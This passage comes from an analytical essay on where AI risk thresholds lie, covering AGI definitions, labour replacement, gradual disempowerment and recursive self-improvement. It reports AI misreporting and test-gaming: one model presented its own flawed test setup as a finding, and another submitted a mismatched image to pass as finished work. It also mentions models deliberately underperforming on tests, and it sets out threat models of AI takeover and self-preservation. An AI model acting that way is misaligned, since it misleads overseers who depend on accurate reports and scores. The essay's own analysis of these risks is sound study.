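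Researchers know little about the causes of uneven competence, partly because they rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studies a small network in an artificial puzzle where the steps are known. To predict what kind of board would come next, the network had to add certain numbers on the current board and keep track of earlier ones. It learned only a patchy version of the addition, which explained some of its wrong predictions. Larger models may have similar gaps in skills that nobody has thought of testing.

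Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, thinks there may never be an AGI moment, because different abilities may reach human level at different times. One could define AGI as arriving when the last ability reaches human level, but by then most of the others would be far above it. The first system to score 100 per cent on the ten-ability exam would probably be superhuman at mathematics, general knowledge and much else. Anyone who waited for that score before taking precautions would face a system much more capable than the ordinary educated adult they were preparing for.

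### Can AI be dangerous without being AGI?

AI has already beaten humans without matching all the skills humans use. In 1997 Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Kasparov was better at judging which moves were worth considering. He would also still have played well if the rules had changed, while Deep Blue would have needed reprogramming. But the rules stayed the same, and Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second.

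In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger that a decent human player would notice. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur on the team, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Before anyone found this flaw, people might reasonably have assumed that any program superhuman at Go could detect such a threat.

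The Go case is also somewhat reassuring, because jagged systems have flaws that people can exploit. But Wang and colleagues found this flaw by playing huge numbers of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from its defeats. People resisting a takeover might get only one attempt, against a system that was adapting to them.

Chess and Go are narrow contests with fixed rules, so they may make substituting one skill for another look too easy. An AI trying to take control of a country would have to handle many different situations, and a single missing ability could ruin its plans. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power. They note that developers work around a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it huge amounts of text to read at the start of each task. This takes a lot of computation and does not scale to work that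 requires weeks of accumulated experience.

Such bottlenecks are a good reason to think that a takeover requires some generality, and perhaps lasting memory, but they are no reason to think it requires every human ability. On the ten-ability exam, keeping a beat and judging music count for one point each. A system that failed only those two tests would score 98 per cent and so, by definition, would not be AGI, but it would be no safer than a system that passed them.

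A system may also be able to rely on others for abilities it lacks. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) suggests combining the strengths of different models to compensate for their weaknesses. A group of models could then do what none of them can do alone. AI systems could also hire or persuade people to do what the models still can't.

AI could displace humanity without being AGI, in the sense of matching humans at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that dangerous AI need not be AGI, and list several kinds that could come before or after it, including AI that can attack power grids and financial systems, AI that can create a pandemic, and AI that can acquire resources and defend its own existence indefinitely. Gradual disempowerment needs even less generality in any one system. A bank could use one program to decide on loans, a court another to assess evidence,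 and a newspaper a third to write articles. Each program might be useless outside its job, and people could still lose influence in all three institutions.

### If human-level AI already exists

Whether AGI is sufficient for displacement depends even more on how AGI is defined. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (*Nature*, February 2026), Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argue that human-level AI is already here. They point out that we regard people as generally intelligent although nobody is good at everything, so it is unfair to demand perfection or complete universality from a machine. They add that a machine does not have to think as humans do. In their view, current language models meet this standard because they can hold a conversation, solve unfamiliar problems and perform at expert level in many fields. In one version of Turing's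 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

If Chen and colleagues are right, AI has had human-level general intelligence for some time. Humans still decide their own future, so that level isn't sufficient for displacement, at least not by itself or straight away. Spectacular ability in one field isn't sufficient either, as the FrontierMath result shows. Someone could argue that current models aren't AGI because they lack long-term memory or make silly mistakes, but anyone who then claims that AGI is sufficient has to specify the stricter level they mean. If they keep adding requirements until AGI includes everything needed to displace humanity, it becomes sufficient by definition, and we can no longer use the term to identify where the danger is.

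A better argument for sufficiency starts from the ways a machine differs from a person of the same ability. One average adult can't take over a country, but Aguirre notes that an AI system with the same skills doesn't get tired, can run faster on more computing power, and can be copied along with everything it has learned. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. Even if each agent was only as capable as a good mathematician, the group would have been far more capable than any mathematician working alone.

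This suggests that an AI system could be at human level in every test and well above it in practice. The tests also leave out the number of copies, their speed and how well they work together. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed and propensity separately from the ten faculties. A million copies of a human-level system might be enough to displace humanity if they had the wrong goals and enough access. A dozen copies on an isolated computer would not be enough, even though they would score the same on the tests.

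ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of general intelligence, focuses on abilities that mathematics benchmarks can miss. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* presents ARC-AGI-3 as a test of how well systems handle novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt, and examines recordings of two 2026 models playing its games to see how they fail. Taking control from people who keep changing their defences would depend heavily on these abilities. But even a perfect score in such games would not show whether a system could run a power station or win people's trust.

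### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Some philosophers think the case for danger from very intelligent AI contains a mistake about intelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) break the standard argument into two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. The second, called the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a superintelligent machine might pursue a goal as pointless as making paperclips.

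Müller and Cannon object that these premises use "intelligence" in different senses. They argue that AI would need general intelligence to outclass humans, and that this includes the human ability to reflect on whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goal one has. If both premises are about general intelligence, the machine could reconsider its goal of making paperclips, and the thesis becomes doubtful. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear whether the machine would outclass humans. They still think that instrumental AI could do great damage if it is badly designed or used.

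The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the standard argument in a reply the same year. The simplest defence is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. A machine that is better than humans at strategy, science, persuasion and engineering could defeat them without ever considering whether winning was worthwhile, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov without reflecting on the value of chess.

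An agent can also reflect on a goal and keep it. A swindler may understand why fraud is wrong and carry on. A machine that considered giving up paperclips would have to judge the change by some standard, and if its only standard were the number of paperclips, it would decide against the change. Müller and Cannon could answer that a being with full general intelligence could question that standard too. Perhaps it could, but nobody has shown that thinking hard about goals reliably leads to good ones, and it would be reckless to assume that it does.

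The defence works, but it moves the threshold away from human-level general intelligence. A takeover depends on instrumental ability in enough areas, whether or not the system has the rest of what we value in a human mind. Legg and Hutter's formula comes close to measuring this kind of intelligence, since the environment fixes the reward and the agent only has to obtain it. But the chess and Go programs show that the range of areas matters a great deal, and we can't tell from a single number for general intelligence which areas a system's ability covers.

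### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre, a physicist, redefines the letters in AGI as autonomy (acting independently), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He sees the danger in systems that are high in all three. He thinks that only humans had this combination when he wrote, and that it is what would allow machines to replace people wholesale.

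Aguirre's three conditions explain better than intelligence alone why some impressive systems are fairly safe. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very good at its task but can do little else. The early ChatGPT could discuss almost anything but mostly depended on people to act on what it wrote. Aguirre's definition also gives developers an alternative to stopping altogether, whereas a definition based on intelligence alone makes every improvement look like a step towards danger. Developers could build what he calls Tool AI, which is powerful but designed to lack a high level of at least one of the three properties.

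Autonomy is hard to define because it depends partly on ability and partly on permission. A system needs to be able to plan and avoid mistakes over many steps, but even if it can, its owner may insist on approving every action. If the owner stopped checking, the system would go from low to high autonomy without any change in the model. An early warning should therefore be based on how autonomous the system could be.

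The three conditions also fit takeover better than gradual disempowerment. A government could follow the advice of a highly intelligent, general system on every question until its ministers no longer understood the decisions they were signing. People might then have lost the power to decide even though the system never acted on its own. Aguirre also worries about AI concentrating power in a few companies, which could happen even if those companies fully controlled their systems.

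Narrower AI could also cause a catastrophe, for example by designing a virus for a terrorist. That alone would not displace humanity, because people would still be making the decisions. So this risk is a weaker objection to using Aguirre's definition as a threshold for displacement than to using it as a threshold for dangerous AI in general.

Aguirre does not specify exactly what counts as "high." He describes his categories as points along continuous spectra, though his strictest version of AGI requires all three properties to match or exceed top human ability. That is surely too strict for a warning, because a system slightly below the best humans in all three could already be very hard to control if it ran as many fast copies. His definition is most useful as a list of properties to watch together. A general and intelligent model deserves more attention when its developer starts letting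 it work unsupervised, even if its test scores haven't changed.

### Applying the four tests

Human level deserves attention because people control the planet largely through abilities that other animals lack. If AI had all of those abilities, people would have no cognitive skill left that made them indispensable. But AI could remove the human advantage in the areas that matter for control long before it matched humans at everything. Under most definitions, AGI is also neither necessary nor sufficient for displacement, which makes it a poor threshold. A very strict definition, requiring expert-level performance in all human abilities and millions of fast copies, comes much closer to being sufficient, but it would not mark where the danger begins.

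AGI does better on measurement. Psychologists have spent a century learning how to test human abilities, and the exams by Hendrycks, Burnell and their colleagues make good use of that work. They can show how close AI is getting to human level on each ability, which is more useful than announcing that AGI has arrived. But the exams have gaps in learning, social cognition and other abilities that could matter a lot for gaining control.

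The fourth test is resistance to cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes raise their scores by training on questions very similar to those in the test, and they recommend rephrasing the questions to catch this. Burnell and colleagues would keep the questions secret and have outsiders check the results. These precautions work against a developer who wants a high score, but they do little against a model that deliberately does badly or a company that wants to avoid the AGI label. Such a company can avoid the label without cheating by choosing a definition of AGI that its model doesn't meet.

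## Is the threshold the point where AI can replace human labour?

Most definitions of AGI compare AI with human minds, but economic definitions are based on whether AI can do people's jobs. This matters for displacement because ordinary people get much of their power from others needing their work. Employees can strike, for example, and soldiers can refuse to fire. If AI could do the same work, people might lose this leverage even if no AI system sought power.

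### Definitions based on work

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations. The list of valuable jobs also changes. Two centuries ago most people worked on farms. Machines now do most of that work, and people moved into other jobs, which became the valuable ones. Unless the definition refers to a fixed list of jobs, the threshold can keep changing as AI advances.

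Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI need not resemble a person, and several narrow systems could together have this effect. But humans stayed in charge through both revolutions, so a change of that size isn't enough to displace them. Such a change is also hard to recognise until it is well under way.

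The "drop-in remote worker" is a more concrete threshold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Such an AI could join a company as a new remote employee does, read the internal messages, use the usual software and work on a project for weeks. The employer wouldn't have to redesign the job. However, AI could do most of a company's work without fitting into jobs designed for humans, just as a dishwasher cleans plates without copying how a person washes them. The definition also leaves out work that has to be done in person, such as that of nurses, builders and soldiers.

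*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick thinks Anthropic's Fable 5.2 almost meets it. But he points out that the definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition of AGI because their partnership agreement would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights once OpenAI reached it. By December 2024 the test was reportedly about $100 billion in profit, according to monkfrom.earth's *Microsoft OpenAI AGI clause died*, a blog post on the clause's history. Profit is a poor measure of capability. A company could earn $100 billion by putting advertisements in a mediocre chatbot, and a system that could do every job might earn little if a competitor gave away something similar.

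In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Under another term, quoted by Willison (2026), Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement meant to give both companies more certainty. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, up to a cap, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* notes that these payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress. The companies thus replaced a capability threshold with dates and a cap on payments, which are much easier to check.

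### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

Experts have given very different forecasts for what sounds like the same event. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and those answers gave a 50 per cent chance only by 2116.

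An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Both questions were about feasibility, so laws and slow adoption don't explain the difference either. One possible explanation is that the researchers who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including some that would be among the last to be automated, and this may have made full automation seem harder.

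The forecasts also changed quickly. In the survey Grace's team had run a year earlier, the two dates were 2060 and 2164. These forecasts are now of historical interest, but they show that a threshold defined as "AI can replace human labour" could move by decades depending on whether people picture tasks or jobs.

### When more AI raises the human share of income

If AI can do some human work and the amount of AI labour grows enormously, people could become less important to the economy or more, depending on how easily AI labour can replace human labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI labour gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to human labour, employers raise the ratio of AI labour to human labour by σ per cent. Left and right shoes have an elasticity close to zero, since left shoes are useless without right ones, while two brands of petrol have a very high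 elasticity.

In a standard model, human labour H and AI labour A together produce the output

Y = (½H^ρ + ½A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Each unit of labour earns the value of what one more unit would add. If H stays at 1, the human share of income is

1/(1 + A^ρ)

At the start A is 1 as well, output is 1, and humans earn half of it. Then AI labour grows to 100.

| Elasticity σ | Total output | Human share | Human income |
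|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 99% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 9% | 2.75 |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 1% | 0.5 |

With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, so A^ρ is 1/100 and the human share is 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, because human labour is the scarce complement to plentiful AI. With σ at 2, ρ is ½, A^ρ is 10 and the human share is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With σ at exactly 1, the share stays at half however much AI there is.

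A small share need not mean poverty. Humans earn more at an elasticity of 2 than at 0.5, because total output is about 15 times as large. Even if AI is a perfect substitute, they earn as much as they did at the start. But the model leaves out land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could outcompete people for these, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grows fast.

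An elasticity of 1 is a mathematical threshold. As AI labour grows without limit, the human share approaches zero if the elasticity is above 1 and 100 per cent if it is below. Just above the threshold, though, the share falls slowly. At an elasticity of 1.01, a hundredfold increase in AI labour lowers the human share only from 50 to about 49 per cent.

No one can find this threshold by testing a model, because the elasticity depends on the whole economy, including what people want to buy, which tasks have to be done together, and what the law allows. The same AI could be a close substitute for doctors in one country but only assist them in another, where a human doctor has to sign every prescription. The elasticity can also change as AI learns to do more tasks, so an estimate from past data may not hold for long. Economists still disagree about whether the elasticity between labour and ordinary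 capital, such as machines and buildings, is above or below 1.

### Bottlenecks, and what happens when they disappear

The best-known reason to expect a low elasticity comes from the economist Charles Jones, who argues with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that tasks which are essential but hard to improve can hold back growth, however good we get at everything else. In the model above, with an elasticity of 0.5, if an input that initially earns a share s of income becomes unlimited, output rises only to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. If software initially earns 2 per cent of income, unlimited software raises output by about 2 per cent. An unlimited input that initially earns a third of income raises output by only half.

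As long as people do the tasks that AI can't, those tasks are the bottleneck and people's work becomes more valuable. A company might use AI to design new drugs in an afternoon and still need nurses to run the trials. This explains why very capable AI could have modest effects for years, but people won't necessarily always do the bottleneck tasks. If robots learned to run the trials, the bottleneck could move to something else, such as electricity, which wouldn't make the nurses' work more valuable.

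In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if growth would stall without it, and supplementary if the economy could keep growing without it. In his model, all the bottleneck work is eventually automated. People may keep some of the supplementary work, such as performing music, but growth comes from adding computing power.

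Wages in this model approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. For example, if computers could replace a bookkeeper for $5,000 a year, no employer would pay a human much more than that. Total output keeps growing while wages stay tied to this cost, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Jones and Restrepo could both be right, because they describe different stages of automation. Bottlenecks protect people's position until AI can do the last essential task. Wages are therefore a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before it is complete.

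Restrepo's title also points to a loss that wages don't measure. People could be comfortable and still have lost the ability to make anyone listen by refusing to work. If half of all workers stayed at home today, the economy would stop functioning, whereas in his model it would hardly be affected.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, starts from the observation that governments, markets and cultures currently serve human interests, though only partly and not inherently. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century.

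Once AI becomes better and cheaper than people at one job after another, a company that keeps humans in every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that does the same risks falling behind its rivals. Managers and ministers can reduce human influence without wanting to, just by trying to keep up. Expecting automation can speed this up, because people have less reason to train for jobs that may soon disappear.

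As institutions need people less, people have less influence over them, both as consumers and as citizens. Workers who lose their wages also lose their say as consumers. Governments have relied on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate people and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits with rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

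Police and soldiers are especially important because they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, but a state with automated forces would not. Culture has had a similar safeguard, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without any human followers.

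When people lose influence in one area, they then lose it in others. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same. People eventually lose influence in every area, even though each AI system may have done what its user asked.

The argument holds only if institutions treat people well largely because they need them, and if competition stops people from keeping important roles.

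### Could owners, voters and courts keep control?

A good objection to the claim that losing jobs means losing power is that landlords and shareholders have power without working. If people owned the AI companies, they could live on the profits and dismiss any AI manager that displeased them. People who own nothing would not have this power, but a world run by a few hundred human owners would be an example of extreme inequality rather than displacement.

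Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may hand over their decisions to AI as well. AI work could be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee, and owners who insisted on understanding everything would earn less. People would make fewer and fewer decisions about what they own, even as their wealth grew. Whether this is displacement depends on whether they could take the decisions back. Someone with an index fund today decides very little about the companies in it, but still has a legal claim on them and can sell. That claim is worth something only if courts and police enforce it, so ownership can't protect people for long if they have lost control of the state.

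Governments could tax AI and pay everyone an income. That would solve poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Pensioners are an encouraging counterexample. Few of them work and they live largely on transfers and savings, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. But unlike a population whose labour AI has replaced, pensioners live among working people who expect to be pensioners one day, and human officials run the system that pays them.

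Rentier states don't settle the question either. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still a healthy one despite its large oil income, which suggests that good institutions can survive when the state needs its citizens' taxes less. But it still needs its citizens as teachers, police officers and soldiers. No country has ever been able to function without its people's work, so there is no direct test.

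Voting gives people power whether or not they have jobs. A majority could ban AI judges or require a human to approve every arrest. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. They also fear that AI could change what voters want. This is plausible, but it would take time, and people could use their votes before it had gone far, so the objection from voting is strongest early on.

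Laws and constitutions can also protect people who have no economic power, such as children. But humans currently write, interpret and enforce them. If AI drafted the laws and they became too complicated for people to follow, citizens would need AI just to know their rights. Requiring judges to be human would help only if the judges understood their cases well enough to disagree with the AI.

Jedlička questions the premise, shared by this and similar accounts, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Unemployed workers would probably try to interrupt that advance, and they would start with a good deal of power because the economy would still need many other workers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that any country that slows down will fall behind. That reply is weaker if competing countries face the same unrest or agree on common limits.

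None of these protections is bound to fail, but each is weaker once people no longer do essential work, so replacing human labour makes displacement easier without making it inevitable. It also matters which labour AI replaces. Soldiers and police officers make up only one or two per cent of American workers, but replacing them would matter more than replacing graphic designers, because the need for people to enforce its orders has long restrained what a government can do.

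### How much work AI can do now

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures whether AI can complete real freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects by 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version.

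When the index began in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Anthropic's Fable 5 a score of 15.8 per cent, against 8.3 for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. Each project had a 24-hour time limit and a spending limit. The spending limit was $50 for the other models and $150 for Fable 5, which is at most a quarter of what clients had paid on average. The newer models also had better software, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work, which may explain part of the improvement.

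Projects that take people longer were no harder for the models. The models still could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The index therefore gives little support to the idea that AI will replace workers in order of how long their tasks take.

AI does much better on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as answering a customer's inquiry or preparing a price quote. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and experts again compare the results with human work. In February 2026, the best model matched or beat the professional on 74 per cent of GDPval tasks, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4 per cent. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, explain that GDPval consists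 mostly of research and writing, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve images, sound and fiddly details, and take people 29 hours on average.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) use a third selection of tasks, drawn only from fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. The best model scored 12 per cent in November 2026, a different result from those for the other two selections. As with the survey of researchers, the distance to the threshold depends heavily on which work is counted.

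Even a perfect score on such tests would not mean that AI could replace the workers. Brand and Burnham note that the model gets a single set of instructions and, on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, exactly the files it needs. Employees have to find out what the client wants, ask questions, and remember what the company decided last month. When AI does the individual tasks, people may spend more time planning and checking. This helps explain why models could catch up with experts on GDPval while the economic effects stayed small, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reported.

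Epoch AI has tried to include this messier part by testing models on its own work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe how Epoch's staff gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. The staff judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that a manager would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing, then presented this as a finding about the models.

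Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard. This result slightly understates how useful AI is, because Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do and that its staff now partly automate. If Epoch AI removes each task once AI masters it, the test will never show a fully automated task.

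Together, these results suggest that AI can do a growing share of office tasks but still can't take over most jobs without supervision. Most of these tests leave out physical work, so they provide much less evidence about it.

### Has labour's share begun to fall?

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, labour's share of income should fall. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits for American employees were just under half of gross domestic income, which is low compared with the past 50 years.

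The 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give for labour's share of income counts some of what self-employed people earn as pay for work, while the lower figure covers employees only. The ten-point gap between them is therefore not evidence that labour's share has fallen.

The cause of the fall is also uncertain. Labour's share in the United States was already falling in the early 2000s, long before companies used language models. Economists have blamed imports, weaker unions, the market power of large companies and older kinds of automation. The share also falls when profits grow faster than pay, even if nobody loses a job, and a boom in spending on chips and data centres could raise profits in this way. The evidence that AI is responsible would be stronger if the fall were concentrated in the industries and occupations that use it most, and continued there after the boom ended. For now,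 labour's low share is consistent with AI replacing workers but is weak evidence for it.

Labour's share is an imperfect measure of people's power. It counts a dollar of a soldier's pay the same as a dollar of a designer's and leaves out the income people receive as owners. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking more specific quantities, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision.

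### What this threshold can and can't do

The point where AI can replace human labour is a better candidate for a risk threshold than the point where it matches human intelligence, at least for gradual disempowerment, because people lose bargaining power when others can do without them. They can lose some of it even before they are replaced, since an employer who could automate a factory next month has less to fear from a strike today. But AI replaces labour job by job, and only a few jobs may be important. Risk therefore rises over a wide range of AI capability, with no obvious threshold within it.

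The point where AI can replace all human labour is a poor guide to when it could take over. An AI that could seize control by force or deception wouldn't need to be able to cut hair or design bathrooms, although it might need to replace the workers who keep its power stations running. Automating only AI research, a tiny part of the labour market, could also speed up everything else. So full replacement of labour isn't necessary for displacement, and it isn't sufficient either, because voters or owners could keep the important decisions.

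Benchmarks can give some warning that AI could replace human labour, while wages and labour's share of income may change too late to do so. But the warning's reliability depends on how accurately the AI's work is judged. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its expensive human judges and adjusted it until it agreed with them about older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 per cent, while the human judges had found 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge could notice the mismatch only by opening the model.

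Developers can also train models on questions similar to those in public tests. The company Mercor compares scores on the public GDPval tasks with scores on its own extended version. Opus 5 scored 85.6 per cent on the public tasks and 62.9 per cent on the extended version, while Fable 5 scored 78.6 and 65.3 per cent. Of the five models listed, Fable 5 had the lowest public score and the highest score on the extended version. The order may have changed because some developers prepared their models for the public tasks more thoroughly than others. The new tasks may also be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain the change in order.

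These errors make AI look more capable than it is, which would lead people to take precautions too early. Once a threshold has consequences, some parties can have an incentive to make AI look less capable. Under the old agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, which is presumably why they wanted outsiders to decide. If a government planned to tax or restrict AI once it could replace most workers, companies would have good reasons to keep a few humans on the payroll and call the software an assistant.

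## Is the threshold the point where AI improves itself?

The leading AI companies employ only a few thousand researchers, so automating their jobs would hardly show in the labour statistics. It could still matter more than automating any other work, because their work produces better AI. I. J. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine to design still better ones, and in 1965 he wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research better. Skill at AI research alone might be enough to start the process, and other superhuman abilities could come later.

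In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain that AI improving itself may not lead to an intelligence explosion if new ideas get harder to find or if the research needs something that AI can't supply. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power.

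### When research feeds on itself

Let A be the level of AI software, measured for instance by how little computation it needs to reach a given performance. In a model that economists use for innovation in general, the growth rate of A is proportional to

(research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. Ten times as many researchers rarely make progress ten times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work and some problems can't be solved until others are. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

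While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), which is A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

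Suppose λ is 0.6 and the software takes a year to double for the first time.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Growth rate after each doubling | 7% higher | 13% lower |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 6 months | 3 years 6 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 20 years |

If β is 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07. If β is 0.8, each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87. After ten doublings, the software is about a thousand times as good in both cases, but progress is twice as fast as at the start if β is 0.5 and a quarter as fast if β is 0.8.

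r is also the number of times the software eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. This makes it AI's nearest equivalent to the k of a nuclear reaction. But r doesn't measure how capable an AI system is. Once AI is capable enough to take over the research and does so, r determines what happens next.

Even with r below 1, automation could cause an enormous burst of progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. OpenAI could therefore run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if an expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models.

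If effort rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.6, progress would immediately become about 63 times as fast. If β were 0.8, progress would then slow by 13 per cent with each doubling, taking about 30 doublings to return to its original speed. A shortage of computing power or the limits of physics would probably stop progress well before then. Whether r is above 1 determines whether the acceleration sustains itself or fades, but not whether it is dangerous.

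### How large is r?

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above 1, the threshold for explosive progress. But the 90 per cent intervals are wide. For two of the three subfields they extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Earlier work suggests the same conclusion but doesn't settle the question. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho found it possible that the returns to research are high enough, but Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, call that evidence imperfect and mixed across fields. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same study and one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the narrower finding that better software alone hasn't sped up the discovery of further improvements enough to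 cause an acceleration. AI would also have to add to the research effort.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast an explosion could be. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of the software raises the growth rate by 31 per cent. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

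A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated work should keep the gain below double, and Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.43, r would still be about 1.4, but progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast, which is less sudden than with a λ of 1.40 but still fast.

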